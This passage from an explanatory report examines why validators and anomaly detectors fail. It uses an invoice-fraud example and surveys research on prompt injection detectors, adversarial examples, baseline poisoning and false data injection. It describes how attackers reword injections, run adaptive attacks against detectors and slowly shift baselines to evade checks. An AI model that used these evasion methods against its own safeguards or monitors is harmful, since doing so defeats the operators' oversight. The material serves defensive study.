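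OWASP's "ground truth data set" has the first meaning. The second is common in research on images. Xu and colleagues point out that ground truth in image classification is based on human perception, so a photograph is correctly labelled "cat" if people see a cat in it. This works for cats but less well for medical scans, where a forged scan can show radiologists a tumour that the patient doesn't have. Their labels would then match the forgery, but a second scan on another machine could contradict it.

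Validation can compare an input with earlier inputs, with people's judgements of those inputs, or with an independent measurement. Of these, only an independent measurement can show that a particular input is false. A format check can catch an invoice that contradicts itself, but it will miss one whose false claims are consistent with each other. A valid signature on the invoice shows who signed it but doesn't confirm that the goods arrived.

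The check has to be independent of the input being checked. If staff confirm new bank details by calling the number on the invoice, they may be calling the fraudster. They should use a number the company had on file before the invoice arrived.

Injections don't fit this scheme neatly, because a planted instruction isn't true or false. Validation instead has to check whether someone with authority asked for the action. Asking the clerk through a channel that the invoice can't influence serves the same purpose as an independent measurement.

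### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its validator detects 80% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be a respectable result in many of the tests above. Each day it catches 80 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs. Only 80 of about 10,080 daily alarms, or 0.8%, are attacks.

In general, if p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

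share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the legitimate inputs produces more alarms than all the attacks together. A better detection rate hardly helps. If the validator caught all 100 attacks, still only 1% of the alarms would be real. Reducing false positives makes much more difference:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, at 80% detection |
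|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 44% |

The table's figures are optimistic, because an operator usually lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, and a higher threshold misses more attacks. A low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its actual false-positive rate could be almost 0.9%. At a million inputs a day, that could mean nearly 9,000 false alarms daily.

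Sending every alarm to a person doesn't solve the problem. At two minutes each, 10,080 alarms would take 336 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. Each person would check 240 alarms, of which about two would be real attacks. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99% of the time, so reviewers could easily fall into that habit. OWASP calls a closely related problem "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve an agent's actions stop paying attention because most of the actions are harmless. Reviewers also have to recognise the real attacks, which even the radiologists who knew about the forged scans mostly failed to do.

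Automatically blocking every flagged input would save the reviewers' time but turn away 9,999 legitimate inputs a day. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues that researchers should judge detectors at low false-positive rates, because false positives interrupt legitimate work and reduce trust in the safeguard.

The problem is easier to manage for a small operator. If the invoice company receives 3,000 invoices a month, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 30 false alarms, or one or two per working day. Most alarms will still be false, but staff have time to look up the delivery record and call the supplier about each one. A service with 10,080 alarms a day would need a way of checking that takes much less work per alarm.

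## What goes wrong when the baseline is unrepresentative?

A validator's measured false-positive rate holds only for inputs like the ones it was measured on. OWASP advises operators to run the validator on normal use and choose a threshold at which the false-positive rate is still acceptable. The invoice company might do this with last year's paid invoices and get 1%, but it can count on that rate this year only if honest invoices still look the same.

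### One missing group of suppliers

Suppose the company gives each invoice a single score for how far it lies above or below the usual pattern. Nearly all of last year's invoices came from established suppliers, and their scores follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The validator rejects any invoice that scores above 2.576 or below −2.576, which would exclude only 1% of the baseline.

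This year the company takes on new suppliers, who send 10% of its honest invoices. Their bank details are recent and their bills have little history behind them, so their scores centre on 2, with the same spread as before. A typical invoice from a new supplier still passes. But one that scores just 0.576 above the group's own average reaches the threshold, and about 28% of the group's invoices lie beyond it. The overall false-positive rate becomes

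0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 28.2% ≈ 3.7%

The company receives 3,000 honest invoices a month and now wrongly rejects about 112 of them instead of 30. About 85 of those rejected invoices come from new suppliers, who sent only 300 of the 3,000.

A manager who sees only the overall rate might think the validator is too strict and widen the threshold. Moving it to about 3.33 brings the overall rate back to 1%, but the validator still rejects 9.2% of new suppliers' honest invoices, while the rate for established suppliers falls below 0.1%. A fraudulent invoice that scores 3, which the old threshold would have stopped, now goes through. If fraudulent scores were spread around 3 as widely as honest ones are around 0, the validator would catch 37% of fraudulent invoices instead of 66%.

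Because the company left new suppliers out of the baseline, it now rejects honest invoices and misses fraudulent ones.

### How far can the false-positive rate move?

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the baseline and Q the distribution of legitimate inputs in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of inputs:

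TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Now let A be the set of inputs that the validator rejects. P(A) is then the false-positive rate on the baseline and Q(A) the rate in use. Since the distance is the largest gap for any set, it also limits the gap for this one:

|false-positive rate in use − false-positive rate on the baseline| ≤ TV(P, Q)

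The distance between the scores of new and established suppliers is 0.683. New suppliers send a tenth of the invoices, so the distance between the baseline and this year's mixture is a tenth of that, or about 0.068. The bound therefore allows a false-positive rate of up to 7.8%, and the actual rate is 3.7%. If a validator instead rejected every score above 1, its false-positive rate would rise by the full 6.8 percentage points that the bound allows, from 15.9% on the baseline to 22.7% in use.

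This condition is demanding when the target rate is low. An operator who measures 1% on the baseline and wants a guarantee of no more than 2% in use needs a distance of at most 0.01. Estimating the distance that precisely from samples is very hard for inputs with many features, such as documents or images, so the bound is more useful as a warning than as a way to certify a validator.

The overall false-positive rate can hide a validator's poor treatment of one group. If the baseline omits a group that sends 1% of legitimate inputs but is otherwise accurate, the overall rate can rise by at most one percentage point, even if the validator rejects everything the group sends.

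Conformal methods seem to avoid the problem, because they guarantee a false-positive rate without assuming any particular distribution. The operator scores n legitimate reference inputs and compares each new input with them:

p = (1 + number of reference inputs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The validator rejects a new invoice if p is at most 0.01. With 999 reference invoices, this happens when the new invoice ranks among the ten highest of the 1,000. If the new invoice is honest and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank, so the validator has a 1% chance of rejecting it.

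The last step works only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the scores would be just as probable in any other order. An invoice from a new supplier is not exchangeable with 999 invoices from established ones, because its score is more likely to rank near the top. If the company used a conformal threshold based on each score's distance from 0, it would still reject about 28% of new suppliers' invoices.

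Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee covers only the average over all legitimate inputs. If the company added new suppliers to the reference set in the right proportion, the threshold would be about 3.33. The validator would then meet its 1% guarantee overall but still reject 9% of the new suppliers' invoices. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks, so a validator could meet it without catching any.

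### How the mismatch arises

An unrepresentative baseline can have several causes, and they don't all lead to the same kind of error.

| Cause | Example at the invoice company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing groups or conditions | Last year's invoices include no new suppliers | Honest invoices rejected |
| Drift after collection | Suppliers raise their prices | Honest invoices rejected |
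| Wrong labels | An auditor marks a fraudulent invoice as genuine | Errors of either kind, and misleading tests |
| Attacks already in the data | Frauds that nobody noticed count as normal | Similar frauds accepted |
| Gradual manipulation | A supplier raises its bills step by step while the baseline updates | Later frauds accepted |
| A narrow collection of attacks | A detector's training examples contain only familiar injection phrases | Reworded injections accepted |

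Conditions missing from the baseline can affect every input at once. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) reports tests of detectors that look for faulty products by comparing photographs with images of normal ones. The researchers simulated two simple changes in the conditions under which the images were taken. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random faulty product higher than a random good one, which is 50% for guessing. The detectors' AUROC fell by between 9.7 and 34.1 percentage points, which was 38% to 74% of their advantage over guessing.

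Some detectors gave higher or lower scores to all products under certain conditions. An operator can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each condition. Other detectors became worse at telling good products from faulty ones within a single condition, and no threshold can fix that. The study used one benchmark and artificial changes, so the size of the loss in a real factory could differ.

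Even a good baseline sample becomes unrepresentative as the data drifts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, calls drift natural and expected. Its examples include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, and a merger after which employees open files they never needed before, which a detector may mistake for a security threat. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone whose social circle grows, so that a detector trained on the old contacts mistakes a normal new one for an anomaly.

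Small shifts matter because the threshold lies in the thin tail of the distribution. If every honest invoice scored 0.5 higher, the company's false-positive rate would double to 2%, and an increase of 1 would raise it to 5.8%.

Some shifts cause fewer false alarms. *USAD* (2026) tested a detector that compares batches of images with a reference set. The harmless batches came from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs modelled on CIFAR-10, and the attacks were CIFAR-10 images altered by projected gradient descent. The detector flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless batches and all of the altered ones. An operator could reduce false alarms further by choosing the threshold on shifted images, but would need examples of the shift in advance. The invoice company also can't wait for a batch, because it has to decide whether to pay each invoice.

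### Wrong labels and attacks in the baseline

Even standard test data can contain wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. Shire and Kim found a lower rate when they audited 200 of the prompts labeled harmless in their benchmark for injection detectors. The first reviewer judged three of them not clearly harmless, and a second, working independently, agreed with the first on 199 of the 200.

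A small share of mislabelled inputs can spoil a measurement of a very low false-positive rate. Suppose 0.5% of the supposedly harmless test inputs are really attacks, and the validator correctly flags them all. If its true false-positive rate is 0.1%, the measured rate will be about 0.6%. The operator might then loosen a validator that was working well.

Attacks in the baseline raise the threshold, which lets more attacks pass. Suppose the company sets its threshold so that it would have rejected the ten most unusual of 1,000 past invoices, but five of those ten are frauds that it paid without noticing. Only five honest invoices then lie beyond the threshold, which is about 2.81 instead of 2.576, so a new fraud that scores 2.7 will pass. Ten such frauds, or 1% of the sample, would account for all ten rejections. If the validator instead measures the distance to the nearest past invoice, a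 single old fraud is enough to let a near-copy pass, because the distance between them will be close to zero.

An attacker can also plant such examples. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and the owners of some of those sites have let their domain names expire. Anyone who buys the names can replace the images. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, about $1,000 is often enough to poison a collection effectively, and in one case $60 was enough. The Centre's guidance is about training data, but an operator who downloads a public collection as a baseline runs the same risk.

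The Centre recommends that whoever compiles a collection publish a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint) of each item, so that users can detect later changes. This doesn't help if the item was already malicious when it was hashed. It also recommends anomaly detection to find and remove poisoned data before training. That would catch crude poisoning, but anomaly detection requires a reliable standard of what is normal, which an operator with a contaminated baseline lacks.

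### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The false-positive rates of injection classifiers depend just as much on the harmless text in their training and test data, even though these classifiers don't compare inputs with a baseline directly. When four groups of researchers tested the open-source detector ProtectAI v2 at its default threshold, the share of harmless text it flagged varied tenfold.

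| Harmless text | Tested by | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts and business emails | Fomin | 4.2% |
| Prompts about security and AI | Shire and Kim | 21.6% |
| Results from an agent's tools | Liu | 30.1% |
| Sentences with words common in attacks | Li and Liu | 43.4% |

An operator who relied on the first figure when using the detector on an agent's tool results could be off by a factor of seven.

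The last row comes from NotInject, a benchmark that Li and Liu (2024) introduced in *InjecGuard* to measure this weakness. They picked out words that are much more common in injections than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". A language model and three human reviewers removed words that had no connection with attacks. The researchers then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and checked the results by hand.

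PromptGuard, an early Meta detector, flagged 99% of these sentences, and two other open-source detectors flagged about 94% or 95%. ProtectAI v2 misclassified a question about whether it was safe to ignore a warning in some code. Li and Liu examined the detector's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word, and found nearly all the weight on "ignore". That word is good evidence of an attack in the training data but much weaker evidence in a programmer's questions.

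Detectors have improved on this test. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the worst affected of several newer safety models flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Most of these models are built to detect harmful content in general rather than injections, which may partly explain why they raise fewer false alarms. In Li and Liu's tests, for instance, the general safety model LlamaGuard3 flagged only one of the 339 sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks.

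Improving attack detection can still increase false alarms. Munirathinam added a method that matches an input against known attacks even when the attacker has replaced some words with similar ones. On one public dataset, a combined score for missed attacks and false alarms improved from 0.03 to 0.38 out of 1, but the false-alarm rate on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

Detectors block some people who are trying to defend their own systems. One of Shire and Kim's detectors, which weighs words and pairs of words, gave a 0.85 probability of injection to a request for help with a system prompt that resists hijacking.

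The same detector's false positive rate varied widely by subject. Shire and Kim gave it 250 harmless texts from each of four fields that were absent from its training data. It flagged no medical texts, 0.4% of the computer code and 1.2% of the financial texts, but 25.2% of the texts from the European Court of Human Rights. The average, 6.7%, is far from the rate in any of the four fields. A hospital might never notice a problem with a detector that a law firm would find almost unusable.

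A prompt's format can matter as much as its subject. Shire and Kim's best detector, a fine-tuned language model, flagged 38% of their harmless prompts about security and AI. When they changed only the format of a sample of those prompts, for example by wrapping the text in the kind of structure that software tools return, the detector flagged 81%.

As with some of the product-inspection detectors, changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1. To keep the combined score for missed attacks and false alarms at 0.95 or more, the best detector still had to flag an average of 22.6% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. In one training run, it gave 32% of its full set of harmless security-related prompts an injection probability of at least 0.9, so these mistakes were not borderline cases.

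### Attacks missing from the collection

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how well a detector classifies attacks and harmless text from a source its developers didn't use. Fomin works for the security company Zenity. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, covering injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

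Researchers usually train a detector on part of every dataset and test it on the rest. Fomin also trained detectors on all datasets except one and tested them on the one left out. With the Llama 3.1 8B model, the chance that a detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless text was 99.6% in the usual test and 91.2% on the omitted datasets. With three other models, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

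The detector missed more attacks and wrongly flagged more harmless texts when it had not trained on examples from the same collection. In a collection of attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, it missed 0.5% of the attacks with such training and 20.6% without it. In emails from the energy company Enron, it flagged 0.8% with such training and 17.4% without it. These comparisons are approximate because Fomin used different samples from each collection for the two tests. The effect also varied by collection. The detector flagged only 0.4% of the texts in one collection of general questions and instructions, even though it had never seen that collection before.

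The gap may arise because detectors learn to recognise a text's source. Six of the datasets contained only malicious texts and five contained only harmless ones, so a detector that recognised the style of Enron emails could label them correctly without using any signs of an attack. A separate classifier identified the right dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as such shortcuts, the results hardly changed, because other features took their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap.

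Released detectors also did poorly in Fomin's tests. ProtectAI v2 caught only 8% of the indirect injections. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

Munirathinam had a more extreme result with a detector that looks for a sudden change in writing style within a document. It scored a perfect 1.0 on injected documents generated for the project, but 0 on 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained reworded injections. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 1 to 0. Combining this detector with handwritten patterns and the method that matches reworded attacks caught 22 of the 30.

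An attacker can reword an injection so that it differs from those in a collection of attacks, which is an obvious way to exploit the collection's gaps. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that detectors trained on a fixed set of templates learn to recognise an injection's wording instead of checking whether it serves the user's task. An attacker can give the same instruction without phrasing it as a command. An operator could add examples of this style, but can't list every way to phrase a request.

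### Does a broader sample help?

Collecting more varied data can correct an unrepresentative baseline, but covering more kinds of honest input often leaves more room for attacks, because some honest inputs resemble them. If the invoice company includes new suppliers in the right proportion, the correct threshold for an overall rate of 1% is 3.33, so the validator misses the fraud at 3.

Injection detectors flag more harmless inputs if their developers broaden only the attack examples in the training data. Li and Liu noticed that their training data included few injections in formats such as spreadsheets and log files, so they added 435 examples in 17 formats. The share of attacks caught by their detector, InjecGuard, rose from 70% to 76%, but the share of harmless NotInject prompts it flagged also rose, from 25% to 36%.

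They addressed this by adding harmless text as well. They gave the detector each token in its vocabulary by itself and noted which ones it classified as attacks. A language model then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector from scratch. The false-positive rate fell to 13%, and the detection rate rose slightly, to 77%.

This looks like an improvement on both counts, but the new training sentences were made in much the same way as the test sentences in NotInject. In both cases, a language model wrote harmless text around one, two or three suspicious words. InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in Liu's tests. The method probably works well on the kind of text it generates and less well on other kinds.

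Shire and Kim's results support this reading. They added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to their training data. The best detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had written for testing, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections. Smaller sets of 100, 200 or 300 prompts also made no clear difference to the rate on the public prompts. They did not try training on prompts chosen to match the public ones, which might have worked better. An operator should therefore collect harmless examples from its own users before paying for a larger set of artificial ones.

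Changing the training method has not solved the problem so far. Fomin tried seven established techniques for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data. They changed overall performance on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the gap.

Another option is to stop comparing inputs with a baseline. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection* describes a classifier trained on normal product images and on artificial faults, which image-editing software adds based on a short description of the product. It scores new images without using reference images. Its AUROC was 94.9% under the original conditions, slightly below the best existing detectors, and 94.1% under the changed ones. When the researchers trained it without brightened and zoomed-out images, AUROC still fell by only 0.7 percentage points. But someone has to write the description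 and check the generated faults, and the classifier may miss a fault unlike any of them.

### Separate baselines for separate groups

The company could give new suppliers their own baseline. The validator would then accept scores between −0.576 and 4.576 from new suppliers and between −2.576 and 2.576 from established ones. Each group would have a false-positive rate of 1%, which no single threshold could achieve.

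However, a fraudster may be able to choose which group an invoice falls into. An invoice that scores 4 would fail both single thresholds, 2.576 and 3.33, but it passes if the sender has just registered as a supplier. The company should at least take the group from its own records, not from the invoice. Even then, it has relaxed its checks for the suppliers it knows least about. It might do better to keep the strict threshold and verify rejected new suppliers by phone. This is feasible for the company, which has about 85 such cases a month, but not for a service with millions of users.

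Separate baselines also leave less data for each group. With n reference inputs, the smallest p-value a conformal validator can produce is 1/(n + 1), so it can't reject anything at the 1% level with fewer than 99. If the company defined a group for every country and trade, many would have too few reference inputs for the validator to protect them.

### Retraining and slow manipulation

Drift requires updates, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends retraining regularly on recent data. The operator then has to decide which recent inputs count as legitimate. Using whatever the validator accepted is easiest, but it can make the original error worse.

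Suppose the company starts with the threshold of 2.576 and, after a year, resets it to reject the most unusual 1% of the invoices it accepted. Every accepted invoice scored below 2.576, so the new threshold is lower, at about 2.43, and the validator now rejects 33% of new suppliers' honest invoices, up from 28%. Each similar update would lower the threshold again. To avoid this, the company needs information about the invoices it rejected, which it could get by investigating a random sample of them.

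*CANDI* (2026) describes how detectors of anomalies in series of measurements can use rejected inputs without investigating them all. The software first finds normal examples that the detector wrongly flags during validation. If an input flagged in use closely resembles these false alarms, the software treats it as probably normal and uses it to update the detector. This could help with honest inputs that are unusual in a familiar way. It could also help an attacker who imitates one of the false alarms, because the software might add the attack to the data that defines normal behaviour.

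An attacker can also move a baseline with inputs that the validator accepts. Suppose the company keeps a separate average for each supplier, and each new invoice counts for a tenth of it:

new average = old average + 0.1 × (invoice − old average)

A dishonest supplier usually bills £5,000, and the company keeps the standard deviation fixed at £1,000, so the validator accepts invoices up to £7,576. The supplier sends one for £7,500, which raises the average to £5,250, so the next can be for £7,750. After ten invoices, each £2,500 above the current average, the average is £7,500 and the validator accepts invoices up to £10,076. It flagged none of them, though it would have rejected a £10,000 invoice at the start.

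A shared baseline is harder to move, because honest inputs keep pulling it back. If the attacker sends a share a of the accepted inputs, each 2.5 standard deviations above the current average, and honest inputs average 0, the baseline settles at about

2.5a / (1 − a)

An attacker who sends a tenth of the inputs can move the average by only 0.28 standard deviations, while one who sends half can move it by 2.5. Giving each supplier a separate baseline makes slow manipulation much easier, because the attacker then sends all the inputs in one baseline and has no such limit.

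In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a network anomaly detector retrained every week. Adding a little more spurious traffic each week made the detector much more likely to miss a later denial-of-service attack.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that operators treat slow changes as more likely to be drift and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. This is reasonable when the attacker is in a hurry but dangerous as a general rule. A dishonest supplier, for example, can raise its invoices slowly so that they look like ordinary price increases. An operator who followed the rule might then retrain the model on the attacker's data as routine maintenance.

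The company can make manipulation harder by keeping a copy of the original baseline and comparing the current one with it. The supplier's tenth invoice, for £9,750, looks normal against the latest average but is 4.75 standard deviations above the original one. An honest supplier whose costs had risen sharply would look the same, so the company would still have to check what it had received for the money. If it adds invoices to the baseline only after such a check, the supplier can't shift the average with inflated bills alone. But the checks delay updates, so the validator will reject more honest invoices if prices really are rising.

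## Can an attack pass validation when the baseline is representative?

Suppose the invoice company repairs its baseline by adding new suppliers in the right proportion, correcting the labels and removing the old frauds. Its validator now wrongly rejects exactly 1% of honest invoices. The company still can't infer how many attacks the validator will catch, because an attacker can deliberately choose an invoice that resembles an honest one.

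The total variation distance, which limited the false-positive rate in the previous section, also limits detection. Let Q be the distribution of honest inputs in use and R the distribution of attacks. Whatever set of inputs a validator rejects,

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(Q, R)

If the total variation distance between attack inputs and honest inputs is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no validator can catch more than 31% of attacks, however good its baseline. If the distance is zero, a validator flags attacks and honest inputs at the same rate. The attacker's difficulty is making an input look honest while keeping it effective as an attack.

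### Searching for an input that passes both checks

An attacker who faces only the model looks for a change δ that brings the model's score f below its threshold τ. If a validator also computes a score s and rejects inputs above a threshold t, the attacker adds a condition:

find δ such that f(x + δ) < τ and s(x + δ) ≤ t

This is an adaptive attack, meaning that the attacker designs or revises it against a particular defence. The extra condition may make the attack only slightly harder. The fraud model in the earlier example had 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and each feature could move by 0.01. Suppose an input scores +0.3, so the model would hold it. A validator computes its own weighted sum of the same features, also with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and rejects unusual totals. Its weights match the model's on 600 features and have the opposite sign on the other 400.

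An attacker who changes every feature lowers the model's score by 0.5 but also moves the validator's total by 0.1. If they leave 200 of the 600 matching features alone, the effects on the validator's total cancel exactly. The model's score still falls by 0.4, to −0.1, and the input passes both checks.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this to ten detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For a detector with a usable score, their attack in effect minimised

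size of the change + c × (classifier's loss + detector's loss)

where the losses fall as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen label and the detector towards accepting the image, and c sets their weight against the size of the change. They defeated all ten. Five detectors made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

One developer team trained a classifier with an extra category for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks on images of digits when the attacks weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected classifier directly, they succeeded every time, with changes averaging only about 10% larger than those needed without the protection. They also attacked it without using its parameters, by training a copy on separate data and attacking the copy. They found that 98% of the resulting images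 fooled the original too.

Another detector compared the network's internal features for each image with a baseline, the features of training images of the same class, and rejected images with few close matches. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector. The training and test images came from the same collection, so an unrepresentative baseline doesn't explain this. The detector did better on handwritten digits, where the attacker had to make changes almost twice as large, and people could begin to notice them.

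One detector measured how much the network's answer varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. It still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack. That attack failed because its loss function gave the gradient search little guidance, so Carlini and Wagner wrote a different loss function. A developer who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

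### A robust detector is almost a robust classifier

Those experiments are old, and a better detector might have resisted the attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification.

In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε around an honest input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must label every altered version within ε correctly.

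Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at distance ε. They receive an input x̂, which an attacker has made by moving an unknown honest input x by at most ε/2. They can classify it as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.

The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. It may find a different input, x′, but x′ and x are each within ε/2 of x̂, so by the triangle inequality x′ is within ε of x. Any input the detector accepts within that distance gets the correct label, so the label of x′ is correct. The same reasoning covers a label from the first step. The procedure is therefore a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

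Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one.

Nobody could run this classifier on a real image. With ε at 8 colour levels, it would have to search changes of up to 4 levels in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which gives 9³⁰⁷² candidates. But the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, limits robust classifiers. A claim to have built a robust detector should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to have built a classifier that is robust at half the distance.

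Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One was feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs on an image and a simplified copy. Its results on photographs implied a classifier at least 67% accurate under attack, at a distance where the best known classifier was 54% accurate. For the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, the figures were 81% and 59%. The most likely explanation is that the detectors' developers had tested them with weak attacks, and most had tried only static ones.

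When developers can prove their claims mathematically, the numbers closely match the theorem. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4 levels, and a separately developed detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against changes of up to 8 levels.

The theorem leaves open the possibility of good detectors. People recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification must be possible. The theorem also allows a detector to handle changes twice as large as a classifier can. It applies only when the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches does not. And an attacker who writes an injection has no reason to keep it close to any particular input.

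### A check that cannot see the change

Some attacks don't need a search because they don't change the quantity the validator checks. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described the classic case in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009). The software they studied is a statistical estimator, not an AI model, but its validator works like the ones in this field.

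A grid operator can't measure everything directly, so it estimates the state of the grid, x, from meter readings, z:

z = Hx + noise

Here x contains the voltage angles at the substations, and the matrix H describes how the readings depend on them, given the network's wiring. The estimator finds the x̂ that best fits the readings. The validator then computes the residual, the size of z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if it is too large. Faulty readings are usually inconsistent with one another, which makes the residual large.

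An attacker picks any shift c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the difference between readings and fit becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly what it was before. The operator's estimate is wrong by c, and the validator has no evidence of it.

Suppose three identical lines connect three substations, and the operator sets the angle at one substation to zero. If the angles at the other two are x₁ and x₂, the meters on the lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in suitable units. With perfect readings, subtracting the second and third from the first gives zero.

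| Readings | What the attacker changed | Mismatch | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 3.0, 2.0 | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 7.1, 3.0, 2.0 | One meter | 2.1 | 1.21 |
| 7.1, 3.0, 4.0 | Two meters, with c = (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The validator would catch the change to one meter. It can't distinguish the coordinated change from ordinary noise, even though that change makes the estimate of x₁ too high by 2.

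No baseline can help against an attack whose tampered readings produce residuals with the same distribution as those of untampered readings, even if the operator knows that distribution exactly. A validator with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 1% of these attacks.

To carry out the attack, the attacker must know H and control every meter whose reading has to change. With m meters and n unknown angles, an attacker who controls k meters must leave the other m − k readings unchanged, so the n numbers in c must satisfy m − k equations. A nonzero solution always exists if m − k is less than n. In the example, controlling any two of the three meters is enough. By the same algebra, the operator could prevent the attack by securing two of them.

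The invoice company has a similar blind spot if it checks that the items on a bill add up to the total, because a fraudster can raise an item and the total by the same amount.

### The same words from different people

An invoice might include a request to send payments to a new account from next month. An honest supplier that has changed banks would write this, and so would a fraudster. The finance director might also send the agent the same sentence as an order. As with the planted paragraph, the words don't show whether the writer has authority to instruct the agent.

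As with the grid, the distance between attacks and honest inputs is zero, so a validator that reads only the words has to treat all three cases alike. However often it flags the sentence, its detection rate on that sentence will equal its false-positive rate.

This limit applies only when the validator's sole input is the text. If the input also includes the sentence's source, the validator can distinguish a sentence in an invoice from the same sentence sent by the director. Someone still has to check the account to tell the honest supplier from the fraudster.

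He and colleagues object that detectors and defences based on prompts, secrets or training all fail to check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. The attacker can't rewrite that request, so the researchers trained agents to reason about whether each action served it. In the researchers' own test of this defence, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one small model and 3.75% against another, which would match 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. The approach works less well when the request is broad, because a payment to a fraudster can seem to follow from "process these invoices".

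### What theory says about filters in general

Mathematicians have proved limits that hold for every filter of a certain kind, though each result has its own assumptions. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that, for some language models, no efficient filter with less computing power than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't.

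The proof assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles are as slow to solve as experts believe. It also shows only that such models exist, not that every commercial model is one. An operator can weaken the argument by using a validator as capable as the agent, but this costs more. The problem arises in practice too, since a small classifier may fail to interpret an encoding or language that the agent can process easily.

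Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier that makes few errors on ordinary inputs must make many on altered ones. Tramèr's theorem extends this limit to detectors, which face the same trade-off on those tasks when the changes are twice as large. (Tramèr's paper has "half" instead of "twice", apparently by mistake.) More computing power wouldn't remove the limit, but nobody has shown that everyday tasks such as fraud scoring are among those it covers.

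### Adaptive attacks on injection defences

For injections, experiments are more informative than theorems. The largest comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences, some against injections and others against jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

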